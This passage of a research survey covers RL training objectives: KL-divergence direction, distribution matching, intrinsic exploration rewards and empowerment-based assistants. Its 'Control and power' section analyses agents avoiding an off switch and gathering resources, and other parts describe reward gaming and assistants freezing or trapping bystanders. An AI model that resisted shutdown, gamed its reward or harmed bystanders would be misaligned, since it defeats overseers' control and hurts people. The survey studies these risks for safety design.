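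Suppose the target gives two good plans a probability of 0.4995 each and a dangerous plan 0.001. The agent can either always use the first good plan or use all three plans equally often. The reverse KL is 0.69 for the single plan and 1.67 for the even mixture, so an agent that minimizes it always uses the good plan. The forward KL is infinite for the single plan and 0.40 for the mixture, so an agent that minimizes it uses the dangerous plan a third of the time. Reverse KL is therefore safer if the target correctly gives dangerous plans low probability, although forward KL preserves more variety.

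Reverse KL is also easier to train with because it needs samples only from the agent, whereas forward KL needs samples from the target or a way to reweight the agent's samples.

### Why trained models repeat themselves

Reinforcement learning tends to make language models more accurate but less varied. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the target distribution that the training objective defines. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the base model, and one scores 0.1 higher. If β, the weight on the KL penalty, has a common setting of 0.001, the target distribution makes the higher-scoring answer e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as probable as the other. If two correct answers score the same, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model, whatever β is.

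Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the target. It takes the good answer z that is most likely under the base and gives every other good answer y a reward of

r(z) + β(log p₀(z) − log p₀(y)).

MARA's extra reward exactly offsets the base model's preference, so all good answers become equally likely in the target distribution. In one test, a small model had to output 1 or 2 at random and earned the same reward for either. Under ordinary training, all but one run ended up always giving the same answer. With MARA, many runs gave both answers almost equally often.

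Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, think the problem is reverse KL, not the target. Their target is the base model's distribution with every incorrect answer removed and the correct ones kept in their original proportions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, using a family of divergences that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. Near α = 1, the model matched standard reinforcement learning on single attempts. At α = 0.25, it solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other method they tested. GRPO, a standard training algorithm, solved considerably more problems than the base model when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had 16.

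The two groups partly disagree about what variety means. Kruszewski and colleagues want to keep the base model's proportions, while GX-Chen and colleagues want rare good answers to become common. The test with 1 and 2 supports both diagnoses. The target explains why the base model's preference for 1 persisted, but it doesn't explain why 2 disappeared unless the base model almost never produced 2.

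Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also found in *The Choice of Divergence* that the direction of the KL divergence matters. Models trained with reverse KL or no KL penalty could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Li and colleagues applied forward KL, or a symmetric alternative, to problems the original model had mastered, and dropped the penalty on harder ones. This improved both single-attempt and multiple-attempt results on mathematics and database queries.

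Developers may not be optimising the divergence they intend to. A language model has too many possible answers to compute the KL divergence exactly, so training code estimates it from samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined four set-ups and found that only one gives unbiased updates. In another, the KL penalty has zero average effect on the model, so it provides no restraint. The version popularised by GRPO trains stably but is biased, so the model doesn't approach the reweighted base model that the theory predicts.

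### FlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, present distribution matching as a replacement for reward maximisation. A small extra network estimates log Z for each question, and training minimises the square of

log Z + log π(y) − βr(y) − log π_ref(y),

where π is the model's probability for answer y and π_ref is the original model's. The expression is zero for every answer exactly when the model equals the reweighted base. Here β multiplies the reward, so it is the strength itself, and Zhu and colleagues set it to 15. They compared FlowRL with GRPO and PPO, another standard algorithm.

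| Test | FlowRL | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 32-billion-parameter model | 48.4% | 43.3% | 38.3% |
| Mathematics, 7-billion-parameter model | 35.6% | 32.0% | 32.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.4% | 35.1% | 32.8% |

The mathematics figures are averages over six benchmarks, and with the larger model, PPO beat FlowRL on two of them. When a language model rated the variety of solutions, FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO.

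The change of objective can't explain all of these gains. PPO and GRPO with a KL penalty have the same kind of target, and FlowRL relies on other techniques too. Without a correction for training on slightly outdated samples, its average with the smaller model fell to 26.7%, below every baseline. To keep training stable, FlowRL divides the log-probabilities by the length of the answer, but it does not divide the reward. Setting the modified expression to zero gives a strength of 15,000 for two answers of 1,000 tokens each, so the working target is much sharper than the formula implies.

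### New targets with a wrong score

Most of these experiments used exact checks of mathematics, code or proofs, so they show that matching can preserve variety when the reward is nearly right. One of GX-Chen and colleagues' tests instead used a learned reward for creative questions. A standard method scored 15.6 on the reward used in training and 1.28 on a separate reward model, while the forward-KL version of MARA scored 15.3 and 1.60. Accepting a slightly lower training reward may have helped, although the separate model is also a proxy.

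The five-outcome example shows how differently these targets can respond to the same errors. "Good" here means a proxy reward of at least 0.8.

| Target | True reward |
|---|---|
| Good outcomes only, in their base proportions | 0.79 |
| Base reweighted at strength 6 | 0.67 |
| Base reweighted at strength 6, with good outcomes made equally likely | 0.47 |
| Probability proportional to proxy reward, no base | 0.45 |

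The first target is the filter that Kruszewski and colleagues use, and in this example it matches a quantilizer at q = 0.2. The third, MARA's, raises e from 0.5% to 31% because it treats rare errors and rare good answers alike. However, its true reward stays near 0.47 at high strengths, where that of plain reweighting falls towards 0.1. The last target comes from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which divides each reward by the outcome's current probability so that the agent has no incentive to concentrate on one outcome. Promoting rare outcomes is risky for a designer who distrusts the score.

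*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that, if the base policy gives every action some probability, the optimal policy under a KL penalty does too. This property of exponential targets prevents complete collapse onto one answer, but it has the drawback that harmful actions never quite disappear. An action with a 0.1% chance per decision has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 independent decisions. A designer can set a harmful action's target probability to zero, as Korbak and colleagues suggest for a chatbot that must never swear, but only if a checker can recognise the action.

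### Targets without a reward

A designer doesn't need a reward function to state a target. Gu, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *BRAXLINES*, describe software for simulated robots in which the designer picks a few features of the state, such as position or speed, and sketches how often each value should occur. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts, and the software records the states it visits.
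2. A classifier learns to distinguish those states from samples of the target. Let D(s) be the probability it assigns to state s having come from the target.
3. The agent trains on the reward log D(s) − log(1 − D(s)).

With equal numbers of samples and a perfect classifier, this reward equals log τ(s) − log p(s). If the agent spends 60% of its time in a region where the target is 30%, the reward there is log 0.5, or about −0.7. If it spends 10% of its time there, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. The reward in a region falls as the agent spends a larger share of its time there, so the agent can't keep collecting it by staying in one place, the way the boat did in its lagoon.

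The target samples can also come from examples of good outcomes, and collecting examples may be easier than writing a formula. The agent then copies the outcomes, but not necessarily the way anyone achieved them. The designer still has to choose which features to compare, and an agent can match those features while failing at the task. In the tomato-watering task, an agent standing at the sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered, would match photographs of watered tomatoes without watering anything.

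## Exploration as the objective

Matching a distribution still requires someone to decide which outcomes should occur. Some researchers drop that requirement and give the agent an intrinsic objective, which scores the agent's own experience, for example by its novelty or variety, rather than success at a task. They argue that purposeful behaviour can still follow, because an agent that can't move well, feed itself or avoid danger soon runs out of new things to do. The designer no longer has to write a proxy for the task, but gives up much of the control that a task score provides.

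### Exploring to find reward, or instead of it

Engineers mostly use exploration to help an agent find rewards it would rarely reach by chance, by adding a bonus for unfamiliar experiences to the task score. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) trained several agents on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent trained on the game score alone did no better than one that pressed buttons at random. An agent trained only on a bonus for unfamiliar screens scored higher, and adding the game score to that bonus raised its score about 20-fold.

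With this use of exploration, the agent still pursues the written reward, including its flaws. A more radical idea is to make exploration the goal instead of reward. In the theory proposed by Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, food and other rewards matter only because they allow an agent to keep moving and trying things.

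### Novelty search

A task score can lead an agent away from the solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which looks like a step backwards. The paper's robot mazes have dead ends close to the goal, so a score based on closeness favours robots that get stuck there.

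Novelty search ignores the score. It evolves a population of neural networks and describes each one's behaviour as a point x, such as the place where the robot ends up. The novelty of x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours μ₁ to μₖ, which come from the current population and an archive of earlier novel behaviours:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k.

With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 metres from its nearest neighbours scores 2, while one that stops in a crowded corner, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 metres from its neighbours, scores 0.2. The highest scorers reproduce, and the archive ensures that repeating an old behaviour scores low. A two-legged robot can at first score well by falling over in a new way. Once the search has tried the different ways to fall, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

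Novelty search solved the mazes in significantly fewer evaluations than a search guided by closeness to the goal, and its two-legged robots walked significantly further than those evolved for walking. But Lehman and Stanley chose a measure of behaviour to suit each task, and they still had to check every robot against the goal to know when to stop. They recommend the method for problems where the scores are misleading and the task limits how many behaviours are possible.

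### Curiosity and the noisy television

A curious agent predicts what it will observe next and receives its prediction error as reward. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes agents that learned to play many Atari games on curiosity alone, and one that got through more than 11 levels of Mario. The agents succeeded partly because game designers arrange levels so that curious players make progress. In some Atari games, exploring did not raise the score.

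This kind of curiosity fails when part of the environment is random. An agent's prediction error falls to zero as it learns the layout of a maze, but not when it watches random events, which it can never learn to predict. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a maze containing a television that shows random pictures, where the agent stands still in front of the screen and keeps collecting reward. When the 2018 researchers put such a television in a maze, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

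According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction error in 1991, and the first remedy for agents being drawn to unpredictable noise dates from the same year. It rewards the fall in prediction error over time, so an agent earns nothing for watching coin flips, which it never gets better at predicting. A later method counted only changes related to the agent's own actions, but it failed when researchers gave the agent a remote control for the television. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to rewarding learning progress, partly because people appear to monitor their own progress when they explore. It still describes robust exploration around such noise as an open problem.

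### Maximum occupancy

Novelty and curiosity depend on what the agent has already seen, so they can fade as the world becomes familiar. The maximum occupancy principle of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues has no such limit. It tells the agent to maximise the entropy, or variety, of its future paths of actions and states. From a state s, the agent maximises

V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [αH(A|sₜ) + βH(S′|sₜ, aₜ)].

H(A|sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at time t, and H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) is the entropy of the state that follows. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts, and γ is the discount factor. An action the agent takes with probability 1/4 contributes ln 4, or about 1.4, and an action it is certain to take contributes nothing. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that path entropy is the only measure that rewards rare paths more than common ones, varies smoothly, and adds up over the parts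 of a path.

This may sound like an instruction to act at random, but random behaviour often leads to dead ends. In a dead end the agent has one action and one next state forever, so its future entropy is zero. Take α = 1 and β = 0, and suppose that every action has a certain result. The best value and policy are then

V(s) = ln Σ exp(γV(s′)), with each action's probability proportional to exp(γV(s′)),

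where s′ is the state that the action leads to. Suppose four actions lead to another state just like the present one and a fifth leads to a dead end, whose value is 0. Then e^V = 4e^(γV) + 1. For γ = 0.9 this gives e^V of about 4¹⁰, and the agent enters the dead end about once in a million choices. An agent acting at random would do so once in five. A short-sighted agent with γ = 0.5 does so about 6% of the time.

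This works only if the agent is rewarded for absolute entropy. If the designer instead penalised the agent's KL divergence from uniformly random actions and gave no other reward, the best policy would be to act at random, which would lead the agent into the dead end one time in five.

### Mice, poles and four-legged robots

The researchers tested the principle in simulated worlds where agents can run out of energy. One world had four rooms, each with a food source in a corner, and every step used a unit of energy. The occupancy agent visited every location unless the food provided very little energy, and it went straight to food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source most of the time. A random walker starved before it had visited much of the rooms.

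In another test, a "mouse" agent had to reach food while a cat chased it. The occupancy agent often lured the cat around an obstacle and then took the food, going clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. The survival agent, which was rewarded for staying alive, went clockwise 90% of the time. On a cart with a hinged pole, the survival agent held the pole almost upright, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side. In the mouse and room tests, the researchers added random actions to the survival agents until they lived about as long as the occupancy agents, so lifespan does not explain the difference in variety.

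Noise can still attract these agents. When moves in one room had random results, agents with a higher β spent more time there. Far-sighted agents mostly left because they couldn't reliably get food in that room. An agent that never needed to eat wouldn't have this reason to leave.

The designer also decides what counts as a dead end. A simulated four-legged robot learned to stand and walk, and sometimes to jump and spin, with no reward. But its run ended if its torso touched the ground, so it could learn a good deal from that rule about what to avoid. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that occupancy agents appear goal-directed because of an implicit survival constraint of this kind. The constraint can't explain all of the robot's behavior, since a robot rewarded for staying alive under the same rule spent long periods without going anywhere.

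### Acting on uncertain beliefs

The original theory assumes that the agent knows the state of its world. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends it to agents that don't. The agent keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to each hidden possibility, and treats the pair (s, b) as its state. The calculation is the same, except that the agent averages over the observations it might make and the beliefs it would then hold.

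The test world is a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in opposite corners. The agent can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it. At each step, a full source stays full with probability 0.8 and an empty one refills with probability 0.2. After the agent leaves a full source, its belief that the source still has food falls to 0.8, then to 0.68, and approaches 0.5.

The occupancy agent roamed between the two sources when it had plenty of energy and headed for food when its energy fell to about half its maximum. The researchers compared it with an active-inference agent, which preferred not to run out of energy and tried to reduce its uncertainty. When the settings gave both agents similarly random policies and comparable lifespans, the occupancy agent travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active-inference agent 3.8 times. Other settings let the active-inference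 agent live longer by staying close to one source, which might suit a designer who cares more about reliability than variety.

### Comparison with task scores and human play

Matusch and colleagues asked how intrinsic objectives relate to task reward and to human behaviour. They recorded 2.1 billion steps from up to seven agents on three Atari games and Minecraft, then calculated each objective from the recordings. To make the calculations feasible, they shrank every screen to 8 × 8 pixels with four brightness levels. They measured human similarity as the number of distinct screens that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw.

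| Objective | Correlation with task reward | Correlation with human similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Input entropy (variety of screens) | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Information gain (knowledge of what follows what) | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Empowerment (influence over the next screen) | 0.41 | 0.66 |

Variety and information gain correlated with similarity to human players more strongly than the game score did. This supports the idea that people do more in a game than pursue points, but the evidence is limited. The comparison covered only 26 pairs of agent and game, and nobody knows what instructions the human players received. The similarity measure also compares what players saw, not what they did. In Minecraft, the agent acting at random had the most varied screens, since moving the camera is enough to produce new images. Correlations in recordings also can't show what would happen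 if an agent strongly optimised for one of these measures.

### Which intrinsic rewards lead to exploration

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, October 2026) addresses that gap by working out what the best possible policies do. It describes a hypothetical machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off a display. Play keeps the display on, with random colours and digits that respond to the agent's buttons, but never reveals whether the alarm will ring. The agent already knows how the display works.

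The researchers judge exploration by whether the agent's records could replace those it would have collected by acting differently. An inspecting agent can simulate the display from the known rule, so its records can replace a playing agent's. The playing agent's records cannot replace the inspecting agent's, because a silent alarm might still ring later. Inspection is therefore strictly better exploration, yet several well-known rewards favour play. The researchers tested other rewards in separate small worlds where one action reveals an unknown fact.

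| Reward | Test | What the best policies do |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely seen observations, over at least 64 steps | Alarm | Play |
| Surprising observations | Alarm | Play |
| Empowerment | Alarm | Play |
| Maximum occupancy | Five states | Learn the fact a third of the time |
| Variety of states visited | Three states | Never learn the fact |
| Discounted information gain | Alarm | Inspect |

Even a reward for changes in belief can lead an agent to learn less than it could. Suppose the agent can learn either four unknown bits at once, or three of them one at a time and never the fourth. If the reward is the total absolute change in the probabilities of the 16 possibilities, learning all four at once earns 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875. Learning three separately earns 1 per bit, for a total of 3, so the agent chooses that option. Information gain, which measures the fall in entropy, avoids this problem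 because it gives 4 bits for the full answer and 3 for the partial one.

Viteri and colleagues prove that the better explorer always has the higher total information gain if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a positive probability. With infinitely many worlds, as in the alarm example, the undiscounted total can be the same for both choices. These results concern ideal policies in tiny worlds, not trained agents. They are also a fairer criticism of curiosity than of maximum occupancy, which aims for variety rather than knowledge.

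### Learning from a single goal state

A designer who wants a particular result can give the agent one example of success and leave the exploration to it. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm one observation of the finished task, such as a lid on a box, and no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals.

The method, contrastive learning, trains two networks to turn experiences into lists of numbers. One network encodes the present state and action as φ(s, a), and the other encodes a possible future state as ψ(g). Training repeatedly presents a state that really came later in the same run alongside states from elsewhere, and adjusts the networks to pick out the real one. The product of the two lists then estimates

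φ(s, a)·ψ(g) = log p(g|s, a) − log p(g).

If an action makes g eight times as likely as usual, the score is log 8, or about 2.1. The policy learns to choose actions with high scores. The new step was to have the robot always attempt the hard goal when collecting data, even before it had succeeded.

Random behaviour did not solve any of the three robot tasks in 600,000 attempts each, or a spiral maze in 400,000. The single-goal method first succeeded after these numbers of attempts, averaged over five training runs:

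| Task | Attempts before first success |
|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 15,895 |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | 11,724 |

All five runs went on to solve each of the four robot tasks, with considerably higher success rates than with a set of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. A standard algorithm with a detailed hand-written reward rarely reached the goals. The robots learned to move the arm, then push objects, then pick them up. In some runs the robot slid the block to the wall and flicked it into the other bin, while in others it lifted the block gently.

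Liu and colleagues also moved the lid or peg by up to 5 centimetres in each direction. The robots coped well with moves made before an attempt and somewhat less well with moves made partway through. In three of the four comparisons, they did better than robots trained on several goals. However, an agent given an impossible goal in a maze headed towards it, got stuck and explored little.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method explores. The agent in effect maximises a hidden reward, ψ(s)·ψ(g), which is high for states that its networks represent as similar to the goal. At first, that includes almost every state. Training lowers the similarity for states the agent has visited without reaching the goal, so the agent tries new ones. Once the agent succeeds, training raises the similarity along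 the successful path, so exploration declines without a preset schedule.

This reward can be wrong even though nobody writes it by hand. When researchers moved an agent close to the goal during training, it went to the nearest area that its networks represented as goal-like, even when the real goal was closer. A picture of a lid on a box also doesn't show that the robot should avoid breaking things on the way to that result.

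### Control and power

The main objection to exploration as an objective is that the designer has little control over what the agent does. Someone who needs a room cleaned gains nothing from a robot that moves around it in varied ways. This is more serious for capable agents, because keeping options open can mean gathering resources and resisting interference. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write of an implicit survival instinct. If the dead end in the earlier calculation is an off switch, the agent presses it about once in a million choices. General results on power-seeking average over many possible goals, whereas these agents have keeping options open as their goal.

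The occupancy agent did not hoard. It left its food once it had enough energy, while the agent rewarded for eating stayed. Defenders can point to this, but hoarding would have been useless because the simulation capped the energy an agent could store and offered no way to raise the cap.

The designer can also change what counts as a dead end by assigning a value to being switched off. If that value equals the value of staying on, the agent in the example presses the switch one time in five. It presses the switch about 0.3% of the time if the value is 5 lower and about 96% of the time if it is 5 higher, so the value has to be about right. Choosing it means writing part of a reward function by hand.

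A designer can also steer a single-goal agent away from particular places. Bastankhah and colleagues set the representation of one room to the exact opposite of the goal's, and the agent found routes that avoided the room both during and after training. They call these experiments preliminary, and the designer has to know in advance which places the agent should avoid.

An agent could also value the freedom of others. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave an agent a randomly moving pet behind a fence and counted the pet's position as part of the agent's state. With β = 0, the agent left the fence open about half the time. With β = 1, it left the fence open almost always, even though using the fence's lever less reduced the variety of its own actions. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent earned its reward from the pet's unpredictability. If the pet had always walked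 the same route, it would have added no entropy, and the agent would have had no reason to let it out.

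## Increasing what people are able to do

Some researchers propose an assistant that tries to widen the range of things a person can bring about, without guessing which of them the person wants. An assistant that infers goals can be confidently wrong about them. Giving the person more options, for example by unlocking a door, can help with many goals, including ones the person hasn't formed yet.

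### Four doors

The usual measure of influence is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions A and the later state S′:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A).

H(S′) is the entropy of the later state, and H(S′|A) is the entropy that remains once you know the action. Noise that the person can't affect raises both terms equally, so a television showing random pictures doesn't increase empowerment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) note in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that when chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results.

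Suppose a person in a corridor can wait or try one of four doors, each leading to a different room, and the fourth door is locked. Waiting and trying the locked door both leave the person in the corridor, so there are four possible results and the person's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An assistant that unlocks the door raises the number of results to five and empowerment to about 2.32 bits, without needing to know which room the person prefers.

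The answer depends on how the designer models the situation. If the person had to try a door and couldn't wait, there would be four possible outcomes before the help (three rooms and being stuck) and four after it, so unlocking the door would add nothing.

### Estimating influence from behaviour

Computing empowerment exactly means searching for the most informative way to act over long sequences of actions. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replace it with effective empowerment, the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour. Their assistant maximises

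E = E Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ),

where aₜ is the person's action and s⁺ is the state at a random later time. Because of the sum, the assistant also benefits from helping the person reach places where their actions will matter later.

If the person in the corridor chooses all five actions equally often, effective empowerment is 1.92 bits before the help and 2.32 bits after it. If the person always takes the first door, effective empowerment is zero before and after, because the action is fully predictable. The assistant then has no incentive to unlock a door the person never tries.

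The estimator uses contrastive learning, like the robot arm that learned from a single goal state. One network encodes the present state and both parties' actions as φ, a second leaves out the person's action and gives φ′, and a third encodes a possible later state g as ψ(g). After training, the difference between the two products is, up to a constant,

(φ − φ′)·ψ(g) = log [p(g | state, both actions) / p(g | state, assistant's action)].

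The assistant trains on this difference as its reward, which is high when knowing the person's action makes the result much easier to predict. With the fourth door locked and all five actions equally common, entering the first room gives a reward of log₂ 5, or 2.32, because knowing the action raises that room's probability from 1/5 to 1. Ending up in the corridor gives only 1.32, because its probability was already 2/5.

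### The link to the person's reward

Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

√E ≤ (β/e) J,

where J is the reward the person obtains, averaged over the goals they might have. The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected reward), so a higher β means fewer mistakes.
- The possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states, so no state is more likely to matter than another.
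- The person and the assistant can reach every state.
- The horizon is long enough, meaning that γ is sufficiently close to 1.

If β is 10 and E is 4, the person's average reward is at least 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. If β is 20, the same E gives a lower bound of only 0.27. The bound is therefore loosest for people who make few mistakes, and raising the bound does not necessarily raise the reward.

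The second assumption is the hardest to accept. People care about a few outcomes and are indifferent to most, so an average over every conceivable goal can improve while a person's actual goal becomes harder to reach. The proof also assumes that the present state makes no difference in the long run, which rules out irreversible accidents.

### Boxes and onions

In the first tests, a simulated person tried to reach a goal on a small grid while the assistant moved obstacles. With two obstacles, the new method eventually did about as well as AvE, an earlier method that estimates empowerment from the variety of places reached by random behaviour. With more obstacles, the new method did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant acting at random.

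The second set of tests used the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated partner trained to imitate human players. The table gives average rewards in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

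Inferring the reward was no better than acting at random in two of the three kitchens, so beating it there is a modest achievement. The assistant's behaviour in Coordination Ring is more informative. It followed its partner's lead, waiting for the partner to put an onion into an empty pot and then adding another, instead of filling a second pot that was nearly full. Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people.

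### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to programming assistants, which often guess what the user intends and write a long block of code that the user then has to fix. Their method, Empower, needs only finished text:

1. Take a program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate how probable each possible length of the real continuation is.
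3. Keep the longest continuation whose probability is above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold the designer chooses.
4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that piece and then stop.

With η = 0.32, the cut-off is a combined probability of 0.8. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the first three have a combined probability of 0.85, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.42. The assistant therefore learns to write the three predictable tokens and leave the next choice to the programmer.

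The method is connected to empowerment because the information that a person's next token carries about later text can't exceed the entropy of that token. Predictable tokens therefore give the person little influence, but a token that is hard to predict may also give them little. An arbitrary variable name can be as hard to predict as the choice of algorithm, and the method treats them alike, even though only the algorithm affects the rest of the program much.

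Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on 4,138 programming problems, each with one solution attempt by the language model Gemma. They then paired the assistants with simulated programmers on 554 problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. They compared these assistants with untrained ones, some of which had a cap on suggestion length, and with assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length. The table shows the share of problems solved.

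| Assistant | Gemma as programmer: Empower | Best alternative | Llama as programmer: Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Most of the gains are well outside the standard errors of one to two points, though the gain from 19.8% to 21.8% is not. Short suggestions alone don't explain the gains. The Llama programmer accepted 54% of the suggestions from an untrained Llama assistant limited to 10 tokens, compared with 32% of Empower's, but solved only 15.6% of the problems with the untrained assistant. Every comparison was with another assistant, so the results don't show how well the simulated programmers would have done alone.

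Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens, in random order and without knowing which was which. They worked on one Python problem, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. Afterward, 78% said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and they deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from Empower. On relevance, 61% favored Empower, but this lead was not statistically significant.

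Empower made about 208 suggestions per person and the other assistant made 333, so people accepted roughly 17 from Empower and 21 from the other. Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, so it contributed less code. People liked it more, which fits the aim of leaving decisions to them. But the study measured preferences and editing, not whether people solved more of the problem. Preference is also a doubtful measure of empowerment. *Who's in Charge?*, a large 2026 study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that optimising for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their long-term empowerment.

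### The person nobody is helping

Helping one person can take options away from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5 × 5 grid with movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. The table gives the share of random layouts in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random did.

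| What the assistant can do | Empowering the user | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box or freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the empowering assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did nothing for the user. When the assistants were more capable, though, the goal-inferring assistant was worse for bystanders than the empowering one. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, which it could remove by freezing the bystander. The empowering assistant expected random movement when it estimated the user's future options, so it had less reason to freeze anyone.

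One way to protect the bystander is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. A sum also allows one person to lose all their empowerment if the other gains enough.

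### Combining many people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design an objective that limits such trades. They first replace empowerment with a measure based on goals. For each goal g that a person might have, C(g) is the probability that they would reach it if they tried, discounted for delay. Their individual power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

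where ζ is above 1, so that reliable options count for more. In the corridor, with one goal for each room and one for staying put, this again gives 2 bits before the help and 2.32 after it, ignoring delay. If the fourth lock opens only half the time and ζ = 2, power is log₂ 4.25, or 2.09 bits.

The power of everyone together is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects those with least power. Take two people with 1 bit each and ξ = 1. The sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so the sum exceeds 1 however powerful the other becomes. No gain for the second person can make up for taking away the first person's last choice between two options.

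This protection weakens as the population grows. With ξ = 1 and two others at 1 bit each, raising both above 2 bits outweighs the loss. Heitzig and Potham prove that the protection holds against gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start at 1 bit, so protecting someone against a thousand others requires a ξ of about 10.

The full objective also penalises power that is uneven over time or uncertain. The robot maximises it only softly, choosing better actions more often but not always, because the measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power. In the only experiment, from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a robot shared a small grid with one person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way without knowing the person's goal. The experiment included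 only one person, so it could not test the formula for combining different people's power.

### When more options are unwelcome

The goal-based measure accounts for the difficulty people can have with too many options. Suppose a person chooses among k options and makes mistakes in the way Myers and colleagues assume, with β = 2. With 6 options, they pick the intended one 60% of the time, and their power is 1.09 bits at ζ = 2. With 20 options, they pick it 28% of the time, and their power falls to 0.65 bits. Heitzig and Potham show that power is highest when the number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), or 6 here. An assistant maximising ordinary empowerment, by contrast, would offer as many options as possible.

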